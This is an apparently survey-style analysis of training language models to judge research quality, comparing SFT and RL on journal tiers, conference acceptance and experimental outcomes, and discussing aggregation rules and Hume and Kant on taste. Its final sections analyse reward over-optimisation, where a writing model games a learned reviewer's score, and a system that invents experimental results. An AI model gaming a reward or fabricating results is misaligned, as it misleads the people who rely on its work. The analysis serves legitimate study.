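SFT therefore settles at a 70% probability of A, while RL keeps raising it towards 100%. A drift penalty as weak as Scientific Judge's would barely slow this down. For a one-word answer, reward and penalty balance once the odds of A have grown by a factor of e^((2q − 1)/β), which is about 600,000 when q is 0.7 and β is 0.03.

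None of this affects accuracy if the user always takes the more probable answer, since both models choose A and are right 70% of the time. But if the SFT model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a fair comparison has to use its most probable answer.

The training method has a much larger effect on confidence. Suppose 70% of the pairs in one group favour A and 95% in another. The SFT model gives A probabilities of 0.70 and 0.95, so an editor can see which verdict needs a second look. The RL model is almost certain in both cases. This comes from the reward, not from RL itself. If the model stated a probability and were rewarded with the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label, RL would have the same target as SFT.

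In return, RL lets the model reason before it answers. Suppose that by working through the two abstracts, a model could split the 70% group into two halves, one in which 95% of pairs favour A and one in which only 45% do. Choosing A in the first half and B in the second would raise its accuracy from 70% to 75%. An SFT model that answers at once would have to make the same distinction without writing anything down. Reasoning should therefore help most when the relevant facts take several steps to work out, and little when the judgement is closer to recognising a familiar type of paper.

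### Predicting the journal from the idea

Gong and colleagues tested both methods on what they call institutional traces, the record of which journals published which work. They covered eight social sciences and sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, authors and journal. The trained model reads the pitch and predicts the journal's tier. The test sets contain equal numbers of pitches from each tier, so random guessing scores 25%.

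For SFT, the correct output was only the name of the tier. Each field had between about 2,100 and 5,600 examples, and the test articles all appeared after June 2025. The best model in each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Across the eight fields, training raised the score for all 24 combinations of field and model, by 35 points on average.

They ran the RL experiment only in management, where they also recruited people to judge the same 120 pitches.

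| Evaluator | Correct tier, management |
|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Model trained by RL, with written reasoning | 40.3% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four SFT models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches from the editors' result. There are too few pitches to rank the four SFT models reliably against each other, but their lead over everyone else is too large to be due to chance.

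Much of that lead probably comes from learning where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 frontier models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into one tier. A model that put every pitch into one tier would score exactly 25% even if it could rank them perfectly. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before SFT on the tiers and 84.3% after, a far smaller improvement than the four-tier results suggest. The editors had a similar problem, agreeing moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on which tier each belonged to. Unlike the SFT models, they had not studied thousands of labelled examples.

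The model could also be learning clues that have little to do with an idea's quality. Gong and colleagues argue against this because untrained models score no better than chance. But an untrained model hasn't learned which clues go with which tier, and training on labels could teach it that. Such clues are easy to imagine in some fields. The psychology list includes journals that mainly publish reviews of earlier research, and the sociology list includes tourism journals. Both pitches printed in the paper also describe the study's design, although the main text says that the pitches leave out methods.

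### How well the models know when they are right

In all 24 combinations, the SFT models were more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong. On the 10% of pitches where a model was most confident, its accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. An editor could use such a model to sort submissions and send the uncertain ones to reviewers. GPT-5.5, answering without reasoning, was right about 32% of the time and overconfident, with an average gap of 0.63 between its confidence and its accuracy.

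However, the SFT models were less well calibrated than the theory suggests. The most accurate management model, Qwen3-4B, had an average gap of 0.36 between confidence and accuracy. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 95% for an accuracy of 59%. SFT settles at the true share only if the model can't memorise individual examples, and these models were trained on a few thousand pitches, repeated two to four times. GPT-4.1-nano finished training with over 90% accuracy on its training labels in three fields, but averaged 61% on new pitches outside management. The calibration results don't include the RL model, so they don't test the predicted difference in confidence between the two methods.

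A Qwen3-30B model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% for the version trained on recent articles. The older model rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the top journals. Its training set was also a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the drop. Gong and colleagues note that it still beat the editors, but its five-point lead is well within the margin of error for such small samples.

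The other test shortened the pitches to 40–60 words. GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small model had apparently learned to rely on something in the longer descriptions that is missing from the bare research question.

### Was the comparison with RL fair?

Gong and colleagues suggest that scientific judgement is tacit, so a model learns it better from examples than by reasoning in words. Their supplement describes an RL experiment that differs from the SFT one in several other ways:

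- **Starting models.** RL began with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-32B, while SFT used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and two OpenAI models. No model went through both kinds of training.
- **Reward.** The exact tier earned 1, a neighbouring tier earned 0.3, and anything else earned nothing. The test gave no credit for near misses.
- **Hints.** When a model got a pitch right at most once in eight tries, training added a hint based on the correct tier. The test had no hints.
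- **Scoring.** The RL result is the average accuracy of eight sampled answers. The SFT models gave their single most probable answer.

The partial credit could do real damage because it favours middle tiers even when they are no likelier to be right. If all four tiers are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325 for naming the top or bottom tier, which has one neighbour, and 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.40 for naming a middle tier, which has two. If a model assigns the tiers probabilities of 35%, 30%, 25% and 10% from top to bottom, the top tier is its best guess, but the expected reward is higher for naming the second tier, "strong" (0.48 against 0.44).

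During RL training, answers also received no reward if the reasoning pointed to a different tier from the final label. At test time, accuracy fell sharply when the reasoning and label disagreed, and approached the SFT models' level when they agreed. This might mean the RL model had not finished learning to base its label on its reasoning, although the two may also agree more often on easy pitches.

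The paper's other evidence against reasoning is that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it (31.2%) than without it (32.3%) over all eight fields. But GPT-5.5 had not learned the tiers in either mode, so this is weak evidence on whether reasoning would help a model that had. The experiment does support a narrower conclusion, which Gong and colleagues also state, that SFT beat this particular RL set-up. SFT of the four-billion-parameter model also took only about one GPU-hour, while RL took most of a week on eight GPUs.

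### Predicting acceptance with both methods

*PaperScorer* makes a more controlled comparison. It trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by both methods to predict whether ICLR accepted a paper, then tested them on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. One version took the paper's text as input, and the other took images of its pages.

| | SFT | RL with written reasoning |
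|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, text | 66.0% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy, page images | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of papers accepted, text | 46.7% | 93.2% |
| Share of papers accepted, page images | 50.9% | 73.1% |

The RL models did worse than a simple statistical formula, which scored 61.1% using features such as a paper's length and number of figure references. *PaperScorer* explains that a single noisy accept-or-reject label gives too little feedback for learning a long chain of reasoning.

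The acceptance rates suggest a more specific cause. Before RL, the text model accepted 99.3% of papers. If it had that chance of accepting each paper and training sampled eight answers at a time, about 95% of the groups would be all acceptances. The model would learn nothing from these groups, except through the fifth of the reward that depended on formatting. SFT doesn't have this problem, because a model that gives rejection a probability of 0.007 has a loss of about 5 on every rejected paper, so the correction is largest where the model is most confidently wrong. The untrained text model in the SFT comparison accepted 99.9% of papers, and training reduced this to about half.

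SFT has this advantage because it is better at teaching a model an answer that the model rarely gives. That is true whether or not judgement is tacit.

After a small correction for overconfidence, the SFT models' confidence also matched their accuracy closely. They were right nearly 80% of the time on the ICLR papers where they were at least 70% confident, which made up about a third of the total. That is close to the best accuracy anyone could expect over the whole test. *PaperScorer* estimates from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees that even a perfect predictor would be right on only about 80% of an evenly balanced set, because the decisions are partly random.

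### Labels from experiments

Journal tiers and acceptance decisions both come from peer review, so Gong and colleagues' models also learn from reviewers. A tier reduces many reviewers' verdicts to one word, and it also reflects the journal's prestige and the authors' choice of where to submit. Labels based on experimental outcomes can avoid reviewers' opinions.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took 6,000 training pairs from conference papers. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the label was the method that won on most of them. They tested on 1,585 human-checked pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.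 To be marked correct, a model had to pick the winning method both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with a search tool for earlier papers, and SFT on the outcomes raised this to 77.0%. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write reasoning for the training pairs, kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on that. It then scored 48%, no better than before. They suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound, because a model that is right about half the time often reaches the right answer for bad reasons. This was SFT rather than RL, but RL with a 0/1 reward would also reinforce unsound reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

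On 45 harder pairs in language processing, the system judged 29 correctly (64.4%), compared with 22 (48.9%) for the majority vote of five experts. "Large margin" somewhat overstates a difference of seven pairs. On 35 unpublished ideas, whose results nobody could have read beforehand, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

In a more telling test, Wen and colleagues added the names of well-known laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas, and the system's accuracy barely changed. A laboratory's fame helps a model predict citations, but it has much less effect on which method scores higher, so training on scores rewards the model less for relying on it. These labels are still biased, because both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, and authors seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones. However, the system's accuracy held up when the older idea was the better one.

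### SFT and RL on experimental results

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares SFT and RL on one base model, Qwen3-8B, using outcome labels. Its dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards for language tasks, with a separate label for each benchmark. SFT trained the model to output only the label. RL gave the model 3 points for a right answer, took away 3 for a wrong one, and added or subtracted up to 1 point for format. The RL runs used DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO, and some began with SFT on examples of reasoning.

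| Training of Qwen3-8B | Main test | Leaderboards outside language processing | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (with reasoning) | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| SFT on labels only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| RL only (DAPO) | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| SFT on reasoning from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| SFT on reasoning from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
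| SFT on GPT-5's reasoning, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |

RL clearly works here, since every RL model beats GPT-5, which scored 61.1% on the main test. The gap between the RL and SFT models is only 4 to 8 points.

Mule and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that RL gives more robust learning. They base it on some of the RL models doing better than SFT on the other two tests. Models again had to be right in both orders, and on the leaderboards outside language processing, none reached the 50% that consistent guessing would score. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, two RL models did better than SFT and two did worse.

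The written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the good results either. The model trained only with RL stopped reasoning during training but still collected its format reward. When Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its verdict. The Dr. GRPO model, which did best on both other tests, reduced its reasoning to remarks such as that one idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. The model trained on reasoning examples and then with DAPO kept its explanations coherent, but it scored slightly below plain SFT on Wen and colleagues' pairs.

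These labels are the most objective, but they measure only benchmark performance. A small adjustment to an existing method can win on a benchmark without interesting anyone, and an important idea may lose at first because nobody has refined it yet.

### Which combinations have researchers compared?

The main systems can be grouped by label source and training method. One of them, *PaperCritic* (2026), is trained to write one point of a review at a time, first with SFT and then with GRPO, using a reward for covering points in a reference review.

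| Source of labels | SFT or other supervised training | RL, alone or after SFT | Both methods on the same labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and their scores | OpenReviewer, CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer | REMOR, ReviewRL, ProReviewer, *PaperCritic* | Mostly as successive stages |
| Conference decisions | *PaperScorer* | *PaperScorer* | Yes, SFT ahead by 10 to 13 points |
| Journal tiers | Gong and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Yes, SFT ahead by 15 to 19 points, but with different starting models |
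| Citations | SciImpact, Hoepner and colleagues' predictor | Scientific Judge, ReviewGuard | No |
| Experimental results | Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues | Mule and colleagues | Yes, SFT ahead by 4 to 8 points |

For reviews, RL usually improves on a model that has already had SFT, and Zeng and colleagues found that RL failed without SFT first. But in the three direct comparisons, none of the RL runs started from the model that had already learned the labels by SFT, which would be the obvious way to combine the strengths of both methods.

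All three also changed the training method and the response format together, because the SFT models answered directly and the RL models were supposed to reason first. Adding a model trained with RL on one-word answers would separate the two. The closest existing run is the one in which Mule and colleagues' model accidentally stopped reasoning.

### Keeping the method and changing the labels

Two of these experiments also give a rough test of changing the source of the labels while keeping the training method the same. *PaperScorer* used SFT on two sets of about 25,000 papers, one from ICLR and one built from arXiv papers written for many conferences. In the arXiv set, a paper counted as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. With page images, the model trained on ICLR scored 68.3% on ICLR papers, and the one trained on arXiv scored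 59.8%. On the arXiv test, the ICLR model scored 64.2% and the arXiv model 71.5%. Training on labels from a different source than the test set lowered the score by 7 to 9 points, while switching from SFT to RL lowered it by 13.

The source of the labels mattered more for Gong and colleagues' models. The Qwen3-30B model trained on management journals averaged about 33% in the other seven fields, while versions trained on each field's own journals averaged 65%. Changing the field therefore lowered the average by about 32 points, compared with 15 to 19 points for changing the method.

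Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because the papers changed too. The size of the method effect also depends on how well the RL run went, and in *PaperScorer* it went badly. Better settings, more data or a better starting model can fix a poor training method, but they can't fix labels that measure the wrong thing.

### Why both papers can be right

Tong and colleagues report success with RL on citations, while Gong and colleagues report that SFT beats RL on journal tiers. The two results are compatible, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Tong and colleagues compared their RL model only with models that had no training on citations. Gong and colleagues' RL model also beat the average untrained frontier model, by nine points, even though it did worse than SFT.

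Scientific Judge was also trained under conditions much better suited to RL. It learned from 720,341 pairs, about 160 times as many examples as the management models had. Choosing between two papers also suits RL better than choosing among four tiers, because a model that guesses at random is right half the time, so there are usually some correct answers to reinforce. A model that never calls a pitch "limited" gets every pitch in that tier wrong, a quarter of a balanced set, and RL has no correct answers there to reinforce. This is presumably why Gong and colleagues needed hints.

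Tong and colleagues also have less noisy labels, because they discarded pairs with similar citation counts. If 70% of labels are correct, the other 30% push the model the wrong way, and the net push is only 0.4 times what it would be with perfect labels. If 95% are correct, it is 0.9 times. Gong and colleagues couldn't filter this way, because a good idea with weak data may end up in a modest journal, and the pitch doesn't show the data.

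The other experiments suggest that SFT would do at least as well as RL on Tong and colleagues' pairs and would also give a usable probability for each pair. Using RL to train a model on pairs of Gong and colleagues' pitches, instead of having it sort single pitches into four tiers, would show how much of RL's poor result there came from the question format.

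## Whose preferences count as the community's?

A label built from many people's behaviour depends on a rule for combining that behaviour, whichever training method is used. The name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" covers two such rules. Tong and colleagues use it for citation counts, where the paper with more citations is treated as the preferred one and researchers aren't asked for their opinions. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had already used it for a system in which people rate each item, and support counts most when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other.

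### Volume and agreement

Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections or background to other people's posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays the notes that raters who have tended to disagree with each other find helpful. Li and colleagues propose that language models write notes too, while people still do all the rating.

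The system models the rating that user u gives to note n as

rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is raters' general tendency to find notes helpful, iᵤ is the user's own generosity, and fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the user and the note. If people like a note because it suits their side, the last term absorbs that support. The note's helpfulness score is iₙ, the appeal that remains.

Suppose a field has 80 experimentalists and 20 theorists, and everyone who values a paper cites it once.

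| | Experimentalists who value it | Theorists who value it | Citations | Score for agreement (μ + iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper X | 64 (80%) | 0 (0%) | 64 | 0.40 |
| Paper Y | 32 (40%) | 12 (60%) | 44 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes that approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0, that all users are equally generous, and that fᵤ is +1 for experimentalists and −1 for theorists. For paper X, μ + iₙ + fₙ must equal 0.8 and μ + iₙ − fₙ must equal 0, so μ + iₙ is 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.50 for paper Y. Y therefore scores higher under the agreement rule, although X has more citations, by a margin wide enough for Tong and colleagues to use the two as a training pair. The sizes of the two camps affect only the citation count.

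Science should not necessarily prefer agreement. One camp in a scientific dispute may be wrong, and it will probably give poor ratings to a paper that proves it wrong. The agreement rule would then penalise the paper even though it settled the question. It would also penalise papers that divide reviewers, which at ICLR have tended to attract more citations.

Li and colleagues foresee related problems with their own proposal. To train a note-writing model, they would first train a reward model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, then combine the predictions into an estimate of iₙ. They expect that maximising this estimate alone would produce safe, bland notes, so they suggest extra rewards for trying something new. They also warn that a model could learn to write false notes that people on all sides find helpful. They report no experiment, so the size of these risks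 is unknown.

Applying their rule to research would be difficult with existing records. A system can estimate raters' viewpoints if they rate many notes, but ICLR reviewers wrote only about four reviews each for 2026, and the public record hides their names. Citation data shows which subfields cite a paper, but it has no equivalent of a "not helpful" rating. A critical citation counts as much as a favorable one, and a researcher who ignores a paper out of dislike looks the same as one who never saw it.

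### What Hume and Kant required

Tong and colleagues describe citation counts as a community verdict and support this with Hume's standard of taste and Kant's idea of a shared sense. Neither philosopher's text fits citation counts very well.

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), argues that few people are qualified to judge a work of art. Good critics need sound sense, a fine perception of detail, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume takes the "joint verdict" of such critics as the standard of taste. He adds that they should study a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused.

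Researchers don't have to meet these conditions to cite a paper. They may have read only the abstract, and they usually know who wrote the paper and where it appeared, whereas Hume wants critics to forget whether they are the author's friend or rival. Selected reviewers come closer to Hume's ideal because conferences choose them to judge, expect them to read the whole paper, and often hide the authors' names from them. They still fall short, since many are overworked and some compete with the authors.

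Citations do better on Hume's other test, time. He observes that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later, while authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular only for a while. Reviewers judge a paper before this test can begin, whereas citations can come from strangers decades later. But Scientific Judge's labels for papers from late 2024 are based on about one year of citations, when temporary popularity would be hardest to distinguish from lasting value.

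Hume writes that each person who comes to admire a real poet causes others to do so, which resembles the way citations lead to more citations. This didn't worry him, because he thought that people of good taste lead opinion and that prejudice eventually gives way. The evidence from psychology is less encouraging, since citations there fall only slightly after a paper fails to replicate.

His standard would best fit judgments made years later by qualified people who had read the paper closely. The expert recommendations on H1 Connect, which are made after publication, are closer to this than conference reviews or citation counts are.

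Hume was also much less confident of lasting agreement about science than about poetry. He says that later thinkers may displace Aristotle and Descartes, while Virgil keeps his readers. His examples of failed science are systems of philosophy and theology rather than experiments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* cautions that his archaic terminology invites conflicting readings. But the essay also distinguishes taste from fact, which matters here because whether a proof is valid is a question of fact, and even a unanimous panel of excellent critics can be wrong about it.

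Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* offers citation counts even less support. He describes a shared sense, or *sensus communis*, as the ability to test a judgement by setting aside personal circumstances and considering how anyone else might judge. This involves other people's possible judgements more than their actual ones, and he denies that the validity of taste rests on "a collection of votes". A hundred people praising a poem can't prove to a reader that it is beautiful, though they may make him doubt his own taste.

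Tong and colleagues correctly summarise the shared sense as considering how others might judge. They then measure it by counting how often others actually cited a paper, which is close to the vote that Kant rejects. Kant accepts that many people's observations can be good evidence on a question of fact. Citations may therefore be good evidence that researchers find a paper useful, but that argument doesn't need a theory of taste. Scientific Judge can help predict which papers researchers will cite, whether or not it fits Hume's or Kant's account of taste.

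Gong and colleagues instead treat taste as tacit knowledge that institutions build up through years of editorial decisions, and that editors can apply without fully putting it into words. If that is right, a journal's record may be a better guide than its editors' answers to a questionnaire. Their model trained on such records did predict journal tiers better than a panel of editors. Kant might have agreed in part, since he thought that taste can't be reduced to rules and needs examples more than any other ability does.

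This view also fits Hume's idea of qualified judges better than citations do, because editors choose their referees. But a record of decisions doesn't show which ones came from wisdom and which from habit, so a model trained on it would also learn a journal's long-standing prejudices.

### When researchers want different things

Hume accepts that some differences of taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which is right. Two recent projects try to learn such differences among researchers instead of averaging over them.

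In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned papers on quantum algorithms into research proposals by rewriting their results as aims or hypotheses. Seven researchers in the field each compared 25 pairs of proposals. Fan and colleagues used 15 of each person's choices to fit a personal model and the other 10 to test it.

GPT-5.5 first scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. These scores are the same for every researcher. The model then prefers proposal A to proposal B if

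U = w · x + Σ αφ

is above zero. Here x is the list of differences between the two proposals' scores, w gives the weight of each criterion, and each φ is a rule that applies only to some proposals, with strength α. Suppose A is one point more novel than B but one point less general. A researcher who weights novelty at 2 and generality at 1 will choose A, and one with the opposite weights will choose B, although they agree completely about what the proposals are like. Every personal model starts from the same "population" weights and rules, and the 15 choices adjust the weights and can add personal rules.

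The shared part of the system learns from hindsight. A "student" model judges proposals using only what was known at the time, while a "teacher" also has the later results, citations and follow-up work. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher revises the student's scoring guide, rules or a memory of general lessons, but not its parameters. A filter rejects revisions that reveal what happened to a particular proposal. For example, the student often treated new combinations of known techniques as fundamentally new, so the teacher revised the guide to reserve the top novelty score for ideas without a precedent.

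The population in this experiment is three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They could see later evidence when they compared proposals, and the majority choice became the label. In a test with a smaller GPT model as the student, hindsight raised agreement with these labels from 0.533 to 0.667. The reported scores are all consistent with a test set of 30 pairs, which would make the improvement only four pairs.

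On the human researchers' choices, the personal models scored 0.693 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the best rival method and 0.479 for GPT-5.5 with the 15 choices in its prompt. But the population model scored 0.680 without any personal adjustment, so the gain from personalising it is equivalent to about one of the 70 test choices. A prediction must be right with the options in both orders, and choices that the researcher felt sure about count for more.

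Fan and colleagues also started from the four-billion-parameter Scientific Judge instead of their population model. After the same personal adjustment, it scored 0.644, a difference of three or four choices. That difference is too small to show that citations are a worse starting point.

The average gain is small, but some researchers disagreed sharply. Two of them judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. A shared model gives both the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of them on each of those five pairs, and it can match at most 15 of their 20 choices. The population model matched 11 and the personal models matched 14. The personal models matched eight of one researcher's choices, up from four, and six of the other's, down from seven. Fan and colleagues chose these two as an illustration, and each person made all 25 choices in one sitting, so some of the disagreement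 may be passing inconsistency.

In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields explored proposals on a website that combined rankings from the personal model and a prompted GPT-5.5. Where the rankings disagreed, they engaged more with the personal model's choice in 68% of cases, excluding ties. Engagement meant opening, editing or adopting a proposal, so this measures interest, not whether the research would succeed.

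Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected much more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 machine-written ideas from −2 to 2, five for each of 400 real research requests. Three language models rated the same ideas, and *TIGER* calls all five raters researchers. Gu and colleagues trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each rater's scores and tested how often it ordered two ideas correctly on 80 requests not used in training.

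| Whose preferences the test uses | Model trained on that person | Model trained on the other person | Models trained on language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Each person's own model did best, but only by 2 and 5 points. That lead may be inflated, because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep. The gap between models trained on people's ratings and those trained on language models' ratings is much wider, though part of it may come from format, since the second group was also given a literature review. These two researchers seem to share much of their taste, and the language models' ratings were a poor substitute for it.

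The reward models then guided the training of small models that propose ideas. One researcher preferred their own model's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17. Someone choosing at random would reach 19 or more about one time in ten. Comparing each person's model with the other person's would test personal taste more directly, but the paper reports such comparisons only for the language models, which preferred the ideas tailored to them 63% to 97% of the time.

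General quality mattered more than personal taste in the one case where Gu and colleagues tested their system without each. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, the full system won 51 of 76 comparisons against a version without the personal reward and 69 of 76 against a version without the general quality checks.

### What a single label leaves out

If the earlier example also included a paper Z that 18 of the 20 theorists and four of the 80 experimentalists value, Z would get 22 citations and lose to both X and Y. If the field had 80 theorists and 20 experimentalists, with the same share of each camp valuing each paper, Z would get 73 citations and win easily. A model trained on citation counts therefore learns that theoretical papers like Z are weak, when the main difference is that the field has fewer theorists to cite them.

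Tong and colleagues match papers by subcategory, which protects a small field that has its own arXiv category, but not a minority school within a larger field. A training pair also needs a gap of at least eight citations, so a small field whose papers rarely get that many contributes few pairs. The model then judges that field's papers mainly by what it has learned from larger fields, especially physics.

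Keeping opinions separate preserves information that a single label loses. If a model predicts each camp's reaction, a user can pick the paper with the most support overall (X), the best average across camps (Y), or the strongest support in any one camp (Z, at 90%). Separate opinions can also preserve different observations. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says the same about a hint of iron. People laugh at both until they empty the cask and find an old key on a leather strap. An average of the two men's scores would have shown only that the wine was fairly good. Similarly, two reviewers who find different flaws in a paper may both be right.

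But keeping every opinion also keeps the noise, so a rule that picks the paper with the most enthusiastic reviewer will often pick one that happened to get a generous reviewer. Averaging within each school of thought would remove much of this noise while keeping the differences between schools, but someone would have to decide what the schools are and who belongs to them.

Researchers choosing their own next project don't need to combine anyone's preferences, so a personal model suits them best. Funders and editors have to reach one decision that they can defend to everyone who applied or submitted. They can fairly object that a list of conflicting predictions doesn't settle which grant to award or which paper to publish.

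Funders and editors do need a rule for combining preferences, but it doesn't have to be part of the training labels. A single label builds in a rule chosen by whoever made the dataset, while separate predictions let a funder choose its own, explain it to applicants, and change it later without retraining the model. A funder with money for ten projects could give eight grants to proposals with broad support and two to proposals that a minority strongly favours. An editor has to accept or reject each paper, but could use separate predictions to see whether a middling score comes from general indifference or from a dispute, and could send a disputed paper to another referee.

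## What happens when a learned judge is used to train a model that writes research?

When a judge's scores are used to reward a model that writes research, the judge's errors affect what the model learns to write. If the judge scores papers with grand introductions half a point too high, the model will learn to write grand introductions, whether or not the research behind them is good. When the judge only scores existing papers, an error on one doesn't affect the next. Good results on existing papers therefore don't guarantee that a judge will work well as a reward.

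### Why the errors grow

A learned judge's scores can overstate quality even before they are used for training. Suppose a model writes n papers and its user keeps the one the judge scores highest. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the papers' real quality, and let mₙ be the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, the chosen paper's score is on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean, but its quality is only r × mₙ above the mean. With r = 0.4, roughly the correlation DeepReviewer reached with reviewers' ratings, the gap is 0.6 × mₙ standard deviations, and it widens as n grows.

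| Papers to choose from | Rise in the judge's score | Rise in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

Here quality still improves, though much less than the score does. But training also changes what the model writes, and researchers measured r on papers by people who weren't trying to please this judge. Once the model finds a trick that raises the score without improving the research, r falls for its papers. Further training can then lower their quality while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation of the reward.

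### CycleResearcher: writing for simulated reviewers

Weng and colleagues first fine-tuned their writing model, CycleResearcher, on accepted machine-learning papers. Given a list of references with abstracts, it writes an outline and then a full paper. In the next stage, CycleResearcher writes three papers from each list, and CycleReviewer, the model that imitates a review panel, scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring papers become a preference pair.

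The model learns from these pairs through Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), with an added imitation term. If x is the list of references, y₁ the better paper and y₂ the worse one, the loss is

L = −log S( (β/|y₁|) log π(y₁|x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂|x) − γ ) − λ log π(y₁|x)

where π is the probability the model gives to a paper, |y| is the paper's length in tokens, and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Dividing by length stops a paper from losing merely because it is longer. The constant γ asks for a margin between the two papers, β sets how much a difference in probability counts, and λ weights the imitation term.

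Suppose β = 2, γ = 0.5, and the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the better paper and −1.1 for the worse one. The expression inside S is then 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the first part of the loss is 0.85. If training widens the difference between the two averages from 0.1 to 0.3, this part of the loss falls to 0.64.

The model could also reduce this part of the loss by making both papers less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls more. The last term prevents this by rewarding the model for imitating the better paper. Without it, CycleResearcher repeated itself and made serious errors, and its simulated review score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

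The loss doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are, so a pair whose scores differ by 0.1 points counts as much as one whose scores differ by three. CycleReviewer's scores are typically off by about 0.9 points, so some pairs probably rank the worse paper higher.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human reviewers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 (ICLR 2024) |
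| All ICLR 2024 submissions | not given | 5.5 |
| Human-written preprints | 5.24 | not given |
| CycleResearcher without the preference stage | 5.12 | not given |
| CycleResearcher | 5.36 | not given |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

The preference stage added only 0.24 points, and choosing the best of 100 papers added another 1.66. CycleReviewer rated the chosen papers far above accepted human-written papers, but three experts rated them below the average ICLR submission.

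The experts may have been stricter than ICLR's reviewers. The last row helps check this, because AI Scientist, an earlier system that prompts commercial models, was never trained on CycleReviewer's scores. CycleReviewer rated AI Scientist's papers 0.7 points higher than the experts did, compared with 2.2 points higher for the chosen CycleResearcher papers. The extra 1.5 points look like over-optimisation, mostly through selection. This evidence is limited, since each expert read only ten papers from each system, and the two AI Scientist scores may come from different papers. The experts also didn't rate any unselected CycleResearcher papers, so nobody knows whether choosing the best of 100 helped.

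CycleResearcher also invents its experimental results. Weng and colleagues say they designed it this way to speed up training. As a result, the reward could not distinguish a method that works from one that doesn't, and a model can earn a higher score by inventing a more convincing results table. CycleReviewer gave these papers an average soundness score of 2.71 out of 4, about the same as the 2.70 it gave real preprints.

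### Scientific Thinker: writing for predicted citations

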